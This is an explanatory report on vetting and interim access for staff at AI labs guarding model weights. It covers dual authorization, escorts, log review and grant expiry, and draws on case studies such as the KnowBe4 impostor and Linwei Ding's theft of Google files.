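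Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 1,000 fully vetted custodians would approve a theft, and 1 in 200 newcomers whose vetting is unfinished would. If the two approvers decide independently, the chance that both would approve a theft is 1 in a million for two custodians and 1 in 200,000 for a custodian and a newcomer, which is worse but still small. However, the newcomer may not decide independently. In her first month she probably can't tell a normal export from a strange one, and she is unlikely to refuse a senior colleague. If she approves whatever the custodian puts in front of her, the chance rises to 1 in 1,000. Her inexperience then weakens the control far more than her unfinished vetting does.

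That also means someone who passes the check shouldn't become an approver the next day. She first needs to learn what a normal request looks like, which might take a few months.

A newcomer on interim access can still request sensitive actions. When vetted staff request one, the requester may also be one of the two approvers. When a newcomer requests one, the lab should require two vetted approvers in addition to her. This goes beyond the ordinary rule, so it passes the card industry's test. Each request takes a few minutes of one more person's time, which is acceptable as long as she makes only a few requests a week.

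Dual authorization is harder to follow in an emergency. If only one custodian is awake when something goes wrong at night, he will be tempted to use whoever else is logged in as the second person. NIST advises organizations to consider the risks of dual authorization where safety depends on an immediate response. A lab can reduce the problem by letting anyone, including newcomers, stop a transfer or shut down a job alone, while requiring two vetted people to restart it. A malicious newcomer could then disrupt some work but couldn't get anything out.

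Dual authorization covers only listed actions, so staff can still read design documents or sit in meetings without approval. It is most effective against the theft of weights, because the lab can name the dangerous operations in advance.

### Escorts

An escort is a vetted person who stays with someone and watches what they do. Governments have long used escorts in buildings where everyone else has clearance. Under the rules of the GCSB, New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, a person who isn't on the unescorted access list may enter a Top Secret area only if someone on the list escorts them and the visit is logged.

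An escort mainly prevents physical tampering. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a case in which attackers posed as janitors at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank to install devices that recorded keystrokes. An attentive escort would have had a good chance of noticing. The same escort might not help when a newcomer is working at a keyboard, because a harmful command can look much like a harmless one. An escort for technical work has to understand it well enough to recognize and stop a harmful command, and most security guards don't.

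Escorts must also keep newcomers from seeing sensitive information on other people's screens. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in 46 companies across eight countries, in which hired testers tried to capture sensitive information just by looking. They succeeded in 91 percent of attempts, and about half took less than 15 minutes. GCSB likewise advises supervising visitors so that they don't see information above their clearance. A lab could seat newcomers in a corner and put privacy filters on the nearest screens, which costs very little.

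The main limit on escorting is the number of people who may serve as escorts. In the SL5 draft's Red Zones, only a SenL-5 holder may act as an escort, and two authorized people must be present at all times. Suppose four newcomers each need 30 hours a week in a Red Zone, and the lab has ten custodians who can each spare 12 hours a week, for a total of 120 custodian-hours.

Every hour with a newcomer in the room uses at least two custodian-hours. This assumes that newcomers don't count toward the two authorized people required, that an escorting custodian does, and that one escort may watch several people. It also assumes that the custodians do no other work during a visit and wouldn't otherwise have been in the room.

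| Arrangement | Custodian-hours a week | Share of the 120 available |
|---|---|---|
| Each newcomer visits alone, with two custodians | 240 | Twice the supply |
| Two pairs visit at different times, with two custodians each | 120 | All of it |
| All four visit together, with two custodians | 60 | Half |
| All four visit together, with one custodian each | 120 | All of it |

The timetable therefore matters more than the number of newcomers. Four people who come in whenever it suits them need twice the custodian-hours the lab has, but on a shared schedule they need only half of what it has. A lab with few custodians should start new people in groups. Arrangements that use all 120 hours would fail the first time a custodian fell ill, so only the shared visit with two custodians is workable.

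The result also changes if an escorted SenL-4 researcher counts as one of the two authorized people. Each visit would then need only one custodian, so separate visits would take 120 custodian-hours a week and a shared visit would take 30. The draft doesn't define "authorized people", but the SL5 Task Force could settle the question by adding a one-sentence definition.

Twelve spare hours is also a generous assumption, since it is nearly a third of a 40-hour week. Custodians have their own work, and sitting behind newcomers for that long takes some of the lab's most trusted people away from it. Some custodians will read their email while they escort, and the escorting then takes up their time without providing much protection.

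### When every research terminal is in a Red Zone

So far, only newcomers have needed escorts. If a lab followed the SL5 Task Force's guidance exactly and put every research terminal in a Red Zone, SenL-4 researchers who had passed their checks years ago would need escorts too.

If 40 SenL-4 researchers each spent 30 hours a week at these terminals, with one custodian for every five researchers, they would need 240 custodian-hours a week. That is twice what the ten custodians can spare, and there would still be nobody to watch the newcomers. With one custodian for every ten researchers, the custodians would have just about enough time, but someone watching ten screens can't follow what any one person is doing.

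The escort also stops being a compensating control, because everybody has one. The lab would have to add another control for the newcomers, such as a custodian who watches only them or a terminal that shows only their own experiment. Either would take a lot of the resource the lab lacks.

It would be better to keep newcomers out of Red Zones for most of the week. The draft also includes Black Zones, which have no network path to protected information. A newcomer could work there on the lab's tools and on public models, then join the other newcomers in the Red Zone for six scheduled hours a week. Four people visiting together would require 12 custodian-hours a week. However, newcomers would do much less of the work the lab hired them for, and the engineer's debugging would suffer badly.

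This problem is still some way off, because no lab is known to have reached SL5. At a lab with ordinary offices and an isolated cluster, the engineer can use the experiment interface from her desk without an escort. If the Task Force decides that the strict rule covers only the Weight Enclaves, most of the difficulty disappears for SL5 labs too. A lab designing a building now can't wait for that decision and would be wise to plan some workspace that needs no escorts.

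### Closer logging and review

A lab could compensate for an unfinished check by monitoring a newcomer as if she were one Sensitivity Level higher and having an analyst review logs of her activity every day.

Automated systems usually look for departures from a person's normal pattern. In her first weeks the engineer has no such pattern, so the system will either raise alarms constantly or treat whatever she does first as normal. Comparing her with vetted colleagues in the same job makes more sense. If they open about 20 documents a day and she opens 300, someone should start by asking her why, because she may only be a diligent new employee trying to catch up.

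A lab with 300 early starters a year, each on interim access for a month, would have about 25 at any one time. One analyst could review them all daily, since ten minutes per person allows for about 40 people in a working day. The analyst needs to understand research work and will need a substitute during holidays.

A lab should keep all of a newcomer's logs until it has decided on her vetting, and for perhaps a year after that. RAND's catalog recommends keeping camera footage and access logs for computing facilities for 90 days. After a 60-day interim period, the lab would have only 30 days left to review records from the first day. If a reference in another country replied late, or a concern came up in the fourth month, the earliest records would be gone. RAND also recommends backups that nobody can change, so that even administrators can't alter the record.

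According to NIST's commentary on insider threats, some insider crimes follow visible problems at work, such as ongoing disgruntlement or conflicts with colleagues. A manager is more likely than a computer to notice these problems, but has little to compare a newcomer's behavior with. A short weekly conversation would help. In the draft, warning signs can lead to suspension of access, so the lab should decide beforehand who may suspend a newcomer's access outside working hours.

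A lab must base closer monitoring only on vetting status. If it read the logs of foreign-born newcomers more carefully than those of Americans at the same stage, it would risk a discrimination claim and be more likely to miss an American with something to hide. The lab should also tell newcomers that it is monitoring them more closely and when that will end. Most people will accept this as part of starting a sensitive job, but discovering secret surveillance would do lasting harm to their trust in the lab.

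Logging is the weakest substitute for vetting because it doesn't stop anyone from stealing model weights, and a record of the theft doesn't help get them back. It is much more valuable when combined with limits on outbound data transfer, which can make a theft take weeks and give an analyst time to notice it before it is complete.

### The impostor at KnowBe4

There is little public evidence on how well these controls work against a new employee with bad intentions. The best-known case is from KnowBe4, an American security training company. Its July 2024 blog post, *How a North Korean Fake IT Worker Tried to Infiltrate Us*, describes how the company hired a software engineer for its internal AI team who turned out to be a North Korean impostor.

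KnowBe4 had interviewed him four times by video and confirmed that his face matched the photograph on his application. The photograph was a stock picture altered with AI. His background check came back clean because he was using an American's stolen identity. KnowBe4 then sent him a Mac, which began loading malware as soon as he received it.

Security software on the laptop raised an alert at 9:55 p.m. on July 15, 2024. When KnowBe4's security team contacted him, he said he was following a router guide to fix a speed problem. They tried to get him on a call, but he said he was unavailable and then stopped answering. At about 10:20 p.m., the team cut the laptop off from the company's systems. KnowBe4 says that he gained no illegal access and that it lost no data. The company shared its findings with the security company Mandiant and the FBI.

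Monitoring and reduced permissions, both of which a lab could copy, have worked against at least one real impostor, a new hire at KnowBe4. Monitoring software raised the alarm, and the team responded within 25 minutes. Reduced permissions limited what he could have reached in that time, because KnowBe4 puts new employees in a highly restricted environment with no access to production systems. If he had started with a full engineer's account, the same response might have been too slow.

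One case can't establish how often these controls would succeed. The account comes from the company, which had an interest in showing that its defenses worked, although publishing the story was embarrassing and to its credit. The impostor was also unusually careless. Many North Korean IT workers with false identities mainly want the salary, and some do the job for months without raising suspicion. An intelligence service that wanted a model's weights would presumably tell its recruit to complete onboarding and wait for his permissions to grow. If this man had done that, he would not have triggered the alert on the first evening.

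KnowBe4 had finished its checks on the new hire and restricted his access because he was new. A lab that applied precautions only to people with unfinished vetting would have given him a full account on his first day. Labs should therefore apply some precautions, such as the reduced permissions and closer log review, to every newcomer in a sensitive role, and add the outbound allowance and the extra approver for those whose checks are still pending.

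## Extending, confirming or withdrawing interim access

The engineer has 60 days of interim access, and by day 60 the lab must extend it, replace it with full access or let it end. Unless one person on the security team is responsible for getting replies from her two references and the company in Toronto, her file may well be unchanged by then.

### Reviews before the end date

That person should chase the open checks every week and review the whole grant on day 30 and day 50. Each review should check whether the team still needs her on the project and whether her permissions match those the head of security approved. The reviewer should take the list of permissions from the access system rather than from her manager, who may not know that a colleague added her to a restricted folder to settle a question. If the team fixed the training fault in week three, the reason for the grant no longer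 applies, and her access should end even though nobody has concerns about her.

A review on day 50 leaves time to verify the engineer's past job another way. If the Toronto company has ignored five emails, it probably won't answer a sixth. The engineer may have kept a T4 slip, the Canadian statement of a year's pay, which names the employer. A former colleague there could confirm what she did.

If the reply to a check is late but likely to arrive, the lab could extend interim access once, for 30 days. The people who approved the original access should approve the extension in writing, and only if nothing adverse has turned up. A request for a second extension usually means the reply is never coming. The lab should then make its final decision without it and record why it did or didn't accept the missing reply.

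### Why expiry should be automatic

A lab will discover its mistakes much sooner if interim access ends unless somebody extends it. An engineer whose 60-day access should have been extended will be locked out on day 61 and complain that morning, whereas nobody complains when access that should have ended stays open.

Merton Miller, a former deputy director of the bureau that ran the investigations, criticized the earlier US system for defense contractors in an article for ClearanceJobs (2018). He quoted official guidance that interim eligibility would "generally remain in effect until the investigation is completed", at a time when Top Secret investigations for contractors took more than 500 days. The current rules set a one-year limit, which is still long but means that someone has to review the case.

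Automatic expiry fails if renewal is too easy. When a screening company falls behind, 20 grants may run out in the same week, and an executive will want to renew them all with one email. The lab should require a separate decision on each person, and the access system should warn managers two weeks before a grant expires to give them time to make their case.

### When a check returns bad news

Suppose the Toronto company replies on day 34 that the engineer left in March, but she put June on her disclosure form. The security team can ask whether it would have granted interim access had it known this at the start. It wouldn't have, because three months are unexplained, so it suspends her sensitive access that afternoon. She keeps her salary and returns to the separate environment where she learned the lab's tools. Two days later she produces a severance agreement showing that the company paid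 her until the end of June. The company confirms this, and the lab restores her access on day 38.

A suspension like this is a pause while the lab establishes the facts, and the lab should describe it that way to her manager. A single member of the security team should be able to impose it at any hour, but the people who approved the grant should lift it. It also needs a deadline, perhaps ten working days, because without one it becomes a refusal that nobody has to justify. If the finding came from a report the lab bought, the legal notice period may lengthen the process.

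Most discrepancies don't call for a suspension. People misremember dates and round up job titles, and a lab that locked them out each time would teach its staff to disclose as little as possible. Charles Phalen, the head of the investigations bureau, told a Senate Select Committee on Intelligence session on clearance reform (*Open Hearing*, 2018) that applicants may add something they left off the form at any time during the investigation, and that this happened "with some regularity". A lab should offer the same chance and treat a correction an employee volunteers very differently from an omission the lab discovers.

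### The insider threat program

Information that counts against a newcomer can also come from outside the vetting file. The SL5 draft calls for labs to run an insider threat program, and Thiergart and colleagues want it to coordinate information security, personnel security, legal, human resources and physical security. Each team sees only part of what a person does. Human resources may know that a newcomer has quarreled with her manager, and building security may know that she has started coming in at three in the morning, but either fact alone probably means nothing.

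When signs of risk emerge, the draft has the program escalate the case, which can include suspending the person's access. It cites NIST control AC-2(13), under which an organization that discovers someone poses a significant risk disables that person's accounts within a set time. The draft doesn't specify the time, but an hour would be reasonable for someone on interim access, since the lab has less evidence in her favor than it has for a cleared colleague.

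A lab that can suspend people quickly can also use that power to silence them. If a newcomer complains that a model is unsafe, the lab could suspend her access a week later and refuse to discuss why. Intelligence staff in the US government have some legal protection against this. In written answers to the Senate committee, defense officials explained that the law forbids clearance decisions made in reprisal for lawful whistleblowing and requires an inspector general to establish the facts when someone alleges reprisal.

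The protection is weaker in practice than on paper. In 2014 the Director of National Intelligence told two senators that inspectors general were examining how to keep whistleblowers' messages confidential while agencies monitored their staff. Four years later, the intelligence community's new inspector general had found no record that the examination took place. If a suspension follows a complaint, a lab should have it reviewed by someone outside both the security team and the person's management.

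### Confirming access and checking again

If checks with the references and the Toronto company raise no concerns, someone still has to decide whether to confirm access. Sixty uneventful days are weak evidence of trustworthiness, because a patient spy would have behaved well too. The decision should rest on the completed file. Preferably, someone who didn't approve the interim access should make it, because the original approver will find it awkward to conclude that the person should never have started.

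Approval covers only the role the lab vetted the engineer for. Her manager reduced her job to about SenL-3 by removing access to the weight files, so passing a SenL-3 check doesn't entitle her to them. To get that access, she would need new screening and, under the draft, would have to sign her access agreement again. The lab should delete her temporary role before assigning the permanent one, or she may end up with permissions from both.

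Under the draft, staff are rescreened at intervals ranging from 18 months at SenL-1 to 13 months at SenL-5, or sooner if continuous monitoring turns up a worrying event. These intervals are short by government standards, since in 2018 the Defense Department was still reinvestigating clearance holders every five or ten years. The SL5 Task Force's June revision adds that a lab in a formal partnership with the government would follow the government's reinvestigation rules instead.

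The draft doesn't specify when the 13-month rescreening interval starts. If a lab counts from the final decision but searched a custodian's court records four months earlier, the search will be 17 months old when rescreening is due. Counting from the oldest check in the file avoids this. The starting point matters more for people who began on interim access, because their early checks tend to be the oldest.

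### After a refusal

When a lab refuses someone, it should cut off her access the moment it tells her, since an hour's warning is long enough to copy a great deal. Besides disabling her account, the security team has to close any open sessions, remove her from shared folders and chat channels, stop any jobs she scheduled, and change passwords or keys she could have seen. She returns her laptop, badge and notebooks, and signs a statement that she has kept nothing else.

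The team should then find out what she did while she had access. An analyst goes through her logs from the first day onward, and a vetted engineer rereads the code she contributed. The team should also record which unpublished methods she learned about in meetings. She doesn't have to lose her job if she is refused SenL-4, because the same file may be good enough for product work.

If a person resigns before the lab decides, the lab will be tempted to close the file. The same person can then return two years later as a contractor with no adverse finding on record. ClearanceJobs (2014) reported that the Defense Department's inspector general recommended continuing adjudication even after someone no longer had access.

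The Washington Examiner's *Poor security policies put national security at risk at defense intelligence agencies* reports an inspector general's finding that none of four defense intelligence agencies consistently updated their personnel databases after misconduct findings or revoked clearances. Of 57 contractors who kept their clearances after an investigation, only 10 had a note of it in one of the databases.

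### Defense contractors in 2017

The best public figures on how often interim access goes to the wrong people come from the Defense Security Service, which in 2017 granted interim clearances to contractors' staff. According to Government Executive's *Leadership Vacancies Have Slowed Security Clearance Reform, Officials Say* (2017), its director, Daniel Payne, said that September that murderers, rapists and pedophiles held interim clearances and that he was withdrawing those clearances every week. He added that the CIA didn't allow interim approvals for new applicants but that the Defense Department's workload made them necessary.

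*No, the Government Doesn't Have a Problem With Murderers Getting Security Clearances* (2017), also in Government Executive, called Payne's remark misleading. He had given no numbers, so nobody could tell whether he was describing a handful of cases or hundreds.

He told the Senate committee in March 2018 that his agency had issued about 80,000 interim clearances to industry in the previous year, and that about 58,000 people then held one, for periods of six months to two years. Over the same year, 486 people in industry were refused a full clearance, and 165 of them had held interim clearances. The agency withdrew 151 of those interim clearances because of something the investigation found, and the other 14 because of something the person did after receiving the interim clearance.

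| Comparison | Share | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 165 of the 486 people refused | 34% | How many of those refused had already had access |
| 165 against 79,490 interim grants in fiscal 2017 | About 1 in 480 | A rough failure rate for interim grants |
| 165 against 63,480 interim grants in fiscal 2016 | About 1 in 385 | The same rate, if most of the 165 began a year earlier |

The first share sounds much worse than the other two, so quoting it alone can make interim clearance look reckless. The rough failure rates are probably too low, though. They compare refusals in one year with grants that may be from another, and more than 700,000 investigations were backlogged, so many bad cases had presumably not been found yet. Even so, the true rate would have to be several times these estimates to reach 1 in 50.

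If 1 in 480 early starters were later refused, a lab with 300 early starters a year would let in one such person about every 19 months. That rate is somewhat reassuring, but defense contractors' staff are US citizens who knew the government would investigate them, and a lab's applicants may differ. The figures also exclude any spies who passed the full investigation.

### The White House in 2017 and 2018

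The White House failed in a different way, by letting interim access continue after adverse information arrived. Rob Porter, the staff secretary, handled classified documents going to the president while on an interim clearance. His two former wives told the FBI in early 2017 that he had abused them. The FBI updated the White House on his investigation in March, July and November that year, according to News 5 Cleveland.

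White House officials gave conflicting accounts of who knew about the accusations against Porter. *Kelly overhauls White House security clearance process after abuse allegations* (Lemire, 2018) cited unnamed officials who said the White House counsel had heard at least some of them at least four times, beginning in January 2017. John Kelly, the chief of staff, said he first learned of a problem with Porter's clearance in November. Administration officials blamed the FBI and the White House personnel security office for not passing on sensitive information. Porter kept his interim clearance until he resigned in February 2018, after the allegations became public.

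More than 130 appointees in positions that usually require a full clearance reportedly lacked one (Roll Call, 2018). They included Jared Kushner, the president's son-in-law and senior adviser, who had worked on an interim clearance for more than a year, according to his lawyer.

On February 16, 2018, Kelly limited new interim clearances to 180 days, extendable by 90 days if the investigation had found no significant derogatory information. He ended top-level interim clearances for people whose cases had been pending since June 1, 2017 or earlier, and asked for status reports at least monthly. He also wanted an FBI official to hand-deliver the files on senior staff and brief the counsel on anything serious in them. Federal Times (2018) reported that Kushner's access fell to the Secret level and that four Commerce Department appointees also had their interim clearances changed or revoked.

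The time limits would have applied to Kushner's long wait, but not to Porter's case in its early months, since the first warnings came well within 180 days. The briefing rule addressed Porter's case more directly, but it still relied on the counsel to act on what he heard. The 180-day limit was also rather tight. Federal Times cites an average of 168 to 208 days for a Top Secret clearance in 2016, so many ordinary cases would have needed the extension.

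A chief of staff's memo doesn't bind later presidents. On January 20, 2025, the White House's *Memorandum to Resolve the Backlog of Security Clearances* (2025) immediately granted interim top-level clearances to everyone on a list that the White House Counsel would supply. The clearances could last up to six months, and the counsel could add people or revoke a clearance. The time limit and the counsel's power to revoke are both improvements on 2017. But the memorandum lists no checks that had to be completed first, and it is unclear what happened to people whose vetting was still pending after six months.

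### What auditors keep finding

Most later audits concern people who left their jobs, but a lab uses much the same procedures to end interim access. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *DHS Did Not Always Promptly Revoke PIV Card Access* found that the Department of Homeland Security sometimes left departed staff with working access cards or clearances. It recommended a specific deadline for managers to notify security officials. Audits in 2007, 2010 and 2018 had found similar weaknesses, according to FEDagent's *DHS Lags on Deactivating Access for Former Employees, Contractors*. The Intercept (2022) reported that the department disputed the size of the problem and promised reforms, as it had after the 2018 audit.

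Other agencies had similar failures. The Energy Department's inspector general reviewed about 2,700 departures and found that staff hadn't updated the access-card database for 39 percent of them, according to FEDweek. The USPS Office of Inspector General found that the Postal Inspection Service had left building access in place for 15 of 23 former employees, and that managers didn't know they were supposed to review the access list every six months. The Washington Times (2024) reported that 13 contractors at the tax agency still had network access after their projects ended.

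ExecutiveGov's *GSA Audit Reveals FAS Mobilized Contractor Workers Despite Lack of Security Clearance* describes contractors who received sensitive government information and equipment before they had the required clearance.

These agencies all had policies but had trouble carrying out a dull task every time, and a busy lab should expect the same trouble. The table lists the recurring faults and signs of each that a lab could look for in its own records.

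| Fault | Sign |
|---|---|
| Repeated extensions | The same names appear at every monthly review with the same check open |
| Permissions that outlive the grant | Accounts, badges or folders still work for people with no current grant |
| Reviewers who treat interim access as final | The final decision cites good work so far and none of the late checks |
| Bad news that reaches nobody who can act | A dated finding sits in the file with no decision beside it |
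| Access that nobody granted | Someone's first login is earlier than the approval |

An analyst can look for several of these in an afternoon by comparing the list of current grants with a list taken directly from the access system. Someone outside the security team should repeat the comparison now and then, because otherwise the team is only checking its own work.

### Forty hires

A lab also has to decide how much access it can tolerate giving to people it later refuses, and how much delay it will accept to avoid this. For example, if a hypothetical lab hires 40 people, gives them all access from the first day, and refuses two after 120 days of vetting, those two will have had 240 person-days of access in total.

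The lab could instead make everyone wait 10 days for the fast checks, a total delay of 400 person-days. If those checks catch one of the two, the other has access for 110 days. Waiting for full vetting prevents all access but raises the total delay to 4,800 person-days. The short wait therefore causes about three days of delay for each day of access it prevents, while the rest of the wait causes 40.

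The next table varies the share of people the lab refuses and keeps the other assumptions the same. The figures are averages over many groups of 40.

| Share refused | Access with no wait | Access after a 10-day wait | Delay per day prevented, first 10 days | Delay per day prevented, remaining 110 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 48 days | 22 days | 15 days | 200 days |
| 1 in 20 | 240 days | 110 days | 3 days | 40 days |
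| 1 in 10 | 480 days | 220 days | 1.5 days | 20 days |

At every refusal rate, the first 10 days of waiting bring far more benefit per day than the remaining 110. This assumes that the fast checks catch half of the people the lab would refuse. Payne's figures suggest the assumption isn't absurd, since 321 of the 486 people refused had not held interim clearances. But some of those 321 may have lacked one for reasons other than failing an early check, and a lab has no FBI file to search.

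Person-days are a reasonable measure for research insights, which people pick up gradually, but not for model weights, because someone who can copy the weights may need only one day. For weights, the lab should count the people it gives interim access, and that number should be zero. The delay figures are too high, because most people can do some useful work while they wait.

The example also assumes that every refused person is dangerous and everyone else is safe, and both assumptions are wrong. A lab may refuse someone who never intended any harm because she has debts, or because a university in a country at war can't confirm her degree. Edward Snowden, whom Senator Mark Warner named as an insider threat at the 2018 hearing, held a full clearance. So most of those 240 person-days would probably go by without incident, and some of the danger would come from the 38 people who passed vetting.

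Faster vetting helps whichever policy the lab chooses. If vetting took 30 days instead of 120, the two people would have 60 person-days of access with no wait and 20 with the 10-day wait. Waiting for the full result would delay staff by a total of 1,200 person-days, a quarter of the total at 120 days. Many labs would benefit more from hiring another person to chase references than from buying another monitoring tool.

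## Vetting people for the most sensitive roles

The engineer debugging the unreleased model works through an interface and never handles the weight files, so the lab can accept some doubt about her. It must be much surer of its custodians. Suppose it has ten, each of whom can help unlock or move the weights. A foreign intelligence service that wants the weights can spend years befriending a custodian or getting its own recruit into the job. Refusing interim access for these posts keeps the lab from giving access to someone whose check later finds a problem, but the lab must still decide how far to trust someone whose completed check came back clean.

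Nobody has settled whether private vetting is adequate. Thiergart and colleagues listed this first among the open questions in their March 2026 draft, and it was still first on the SL5 Task Force's list after the June update.

### Spies who passed their vetting

A check before hiring can only find problems that already exist. Katherine Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (2017), written for a Defense Department research center, covers 209 people who spied between 1947 and 2015. Most of them held clearances, and few had taken their jobs in order to spy. They usually began spying years later, often after money trouble, a grievance or a personal crisis, so their original vetting may have been accurate at the time.

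Aldrich Ames had worked for the CIA for more than 20 years when he began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985. He then passed two polygraph tests before his arrest in 1994. Ana Montes's case is rarer and more worrying because she had agreed to help Cuban intelligence before the Defense Intelligence Agency hired her in 1985. Her background check didn't reveal this, and she worked there until 2001.

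Such research can only count spies who were caught. A spy trained and planted by a skilled intelligence service is probably harder to catch than a clerk in debt who offers secrets to an embassy, so the true share of planted spies may be higher than the known cases suggest. Labs should still expect most of the danger to come from people who were honest when they were hired.

That makes the years after vetting at least as important as the vetting itself. If a stranger offers a custodian money, or police visit her relatives abroad, she needs to be able to report it without losing her job. Sella Nevo, who worked on RAND's report on securing model weights, wants clear procedures for AI staff to contact government agencies about threats and suspicious approaches. Nevo adds in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that people who could undermine the security of important systems on their own may eventually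 need special protection. A lab could start with something more modest, such as an emergency loan fund for custodians. Lending a custodian $50,000 would cost the lab far less than letting her become indebted to someone who wants to exploit her access.

### Linwei Ding at Google

The closest public case at an AI developer is Linwei Ding's. He took designs for Google's AI supercomputers and their software, not model weights. Google hired him as a software engineer in 2019. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began copying confidential files to a personal account on May 21, 2022. About three weeks later, the head of Rongshu, a young Chinese company, emailed him about a post as chief technology officer that paid around $14,800 a month. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own AI company, Zhisuan, in Shanghai. He did not tell Google about either company.

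A stricter check in 2019 would probably have cleared him. He had moved to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree and worked for several other Silicon Valley companies, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Nothing in the indictment suggests he did anything wrong before 2022.

Frequent rescreening might not have caught him in time either. If Google had rechecked him every 13 months from his first day, as the SL5 draft requires for custodians, two of the checks would have been in August 2022 and September 2023. In August 2022, the main evidence against him outside Google's own systems was in his private email. By September 2023, a search of Chinese business records might have found Zhisuan, but the main series of uploads had ended that May.

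Google also had many of the controls that a lab would use to make up for weak vetting. It logged file transfers, compared where people badged in with where they logged in, and limited network access for staff traveling in China. Ding evaded the file-transfer logging for a time by pasting material into the notes application on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading them. While he was in China in December 2023, a colleague, whom Mint identifies as an intern, scanned Ding's badge at the office on three days so that he appeared to be at work.

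Google noticed a new upload that December. Ding told an investigator that he only wanted a record of his work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He kept his network access for another three weeks, until Google learned that he had pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. Google searched his full history only after that, and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023, the earliest of which had been in the logs for 19 months. A lab that finds one unexplained transfer by a custodian should read all of that person's logs the same day, and suspend their access while it does so.

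In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets, but Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage verdict in August. He wrote that the trial evidence hadn't linked the people Ding worked with in China to the Chinese government, according to the order quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). He then sentenced Ding to about a year in prison for the thefts. The Justice Department is appealing the espionage ruling, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

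If the judge is right that Ding wanted to run a company, questions about foreign intelligence contacts would not have revealed his motive. Labs should ask custodians about outside businesses, job offers and investors as seriously as they ask about relatives abroad. They also shouldn't expect the courts to deter people. Besides the prison term, Ding owes a $25,000 fine and about $189,000 in restitution, and someone who expects to found a valuable company may consider those penalties a tolerable risk.

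### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Even a fairly accurate test flags mostly innocent people when almost everyone who takes it is innocent. The US National Research Council illustrated this in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) with a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 people, 10 of whom are spies. If examiners set the polygraph to catch 8 of the 10, it also flags 1,598 of the 9,990 innocent people. Only 8 of the 1,606 people who fail, about 1 in 200, are spies.

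The calculation needs three numbers. Call the share of spies among the people tested *p*, the share of spies whom the test catches *s*, and the share of innocent people whom it wrongly flags *f*. Then:

share of flagged people who are spies = (p × s) ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Here *p* is 0.001, *s* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.16. The result is 0.0008 ÷ (0.0008 + 0.15984), or about 0.5 percent.

Examiners can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger signs of deception before they fail anyone. In the council's stricter version, the test flags only 39 innocent people, but it catches only 2 of the 10 spies. The table shows both settings. Its last two rows apply the same error rates to a group in which 1 person in 100 is a spy, because a foreign service would aim its recruits at custodian posts rather than the general workforce.

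| Spies among those tested | Setting | Spies caught | Chance that a flagged person is a spy | Chance that a person who passes is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Lenient about false alarms | 80% | 1 in 200 | 1 in 4,200 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Strict about false alarms | 20% | 1 in 20 | 1 in 1,250 |
| 1 in 100 | Lenient about false alarms | 80% | 1 in 21 | 1 in 420 |
| 1 in 100 | Strict about false alarms | 20% | 1 in 3 | 1 in 125 |

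The council concluded that this is a bad trade-off for screening a large workforce, since an agency must either accuse many loyal employees or miss most of the spies. The trade-off is different for a lab choosing ten custodians. If the lab has 60 qualified candidates and the test flags ten of them, it can still fill the posts from the other 50. The lab loses little, but the ten people it turns away are harmed, and nearly all of them are innocent. So a flag can justify more questions or a different job, but it is very weak evidence of guilt and doesn't belong in anyone's permanent record.

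Passing the polygraph has some value too. In the first row, it lowers the chance that someone is a spy from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 4,200. This assumes professionally trained spies fail as often as amateurs, which the careers of Ames and Montes give good reason to doubt. The council also assumed a more accurate polygraph than it expected in real screening.

US law bars private labs from polygraphing applicants, but the same formula applies to interviews, background checks and software that scores people's behavior. A monitoring product that wrongly flags 1 percent of people each week would raise about ten false alarms a week among 1,000 employees, however many spies it could catch. A lab thinking of buying one should ask separately for the share of spies it catches (*s*) and the share of innocent people it flags (*f*), because a vendor can claim high "accuracy" for a tool that clears nearly everybody.

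### Government vetting or private vetting

The SL5 Task Force's March draft relied on a private scheme of five Sensitivity Levels and said labs "may need to pursue" government help. The June revision puts the government partnership first and the private scheme second, and adds that the latter "would benefit greatly from government information-sharing." The sentence allowing provisional access is the same in both versions. The June wording appears on what looks like a development copy of the group's website, so the official text could differ.

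The drafters seem less confident than before that private vetting can work alone at the highest tiers. The table compares their two paths with a mixed approach, in which the lab runs the process and the government shares what it knows.

| | Government partnership | Private scheme | Private scheme with government information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Police, immigration and intelligence files, plus the full investigation | Courts, former employers, public sources and the person's own account | The private sources, plus a warning or recommendation from the government |
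| Legal authority | Exists for government posts, contractors and classified access; may need extending | Ordinary employment and privacy law | An agreement with agencies, and possibly changes to state law |
| Speed | Often more than six months for Top Secret | Weeks, or months for a complicated history | Unknown |
| Independence | Adjudicators don't work for the lab | The lab judges its own staff | The lab decides but would rarely ignore a warning |
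| Foreign staff | Normally can't get a clearance | Can qualify | Can qualify if agencies agree to check them |
| Appeal | Written reasons and an appeal, with national security exceptions | Whatever the lab offers | Difficult if the reasons stay secret |

The government's great advantage in vetting is its records, which help most against the attackers the SL5 drafters worry about most. They help less with someone like Ding, about whom the government may have had no more warning than Google did.

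Legal authority is a harder problem. ODNI's *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards* (2024) rests on laws and orders, including ones on access to classified information, suitability for government jobs, and the fitness of contractors' employees. A custodian guarding a lab's commercial model falls outside those categories unless the lab has a suitable government contract or the government classifies the model. The Task Force therefore warns that the partnership may need new legal authority.

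Waits could also get longer. The government is still building the computer platform for its investigations, adjudications and continuous vetting. ExecutiveGov reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, warned in 2026 that the project still lacked a fully reliable schedule and could face more delays. Ten custodians from each of five labs would add only 50 cases, so an agency could probably give them priority. If the partnership grew to cover every researcher at SenL-4, the labs' cases would join the ordinary queue.

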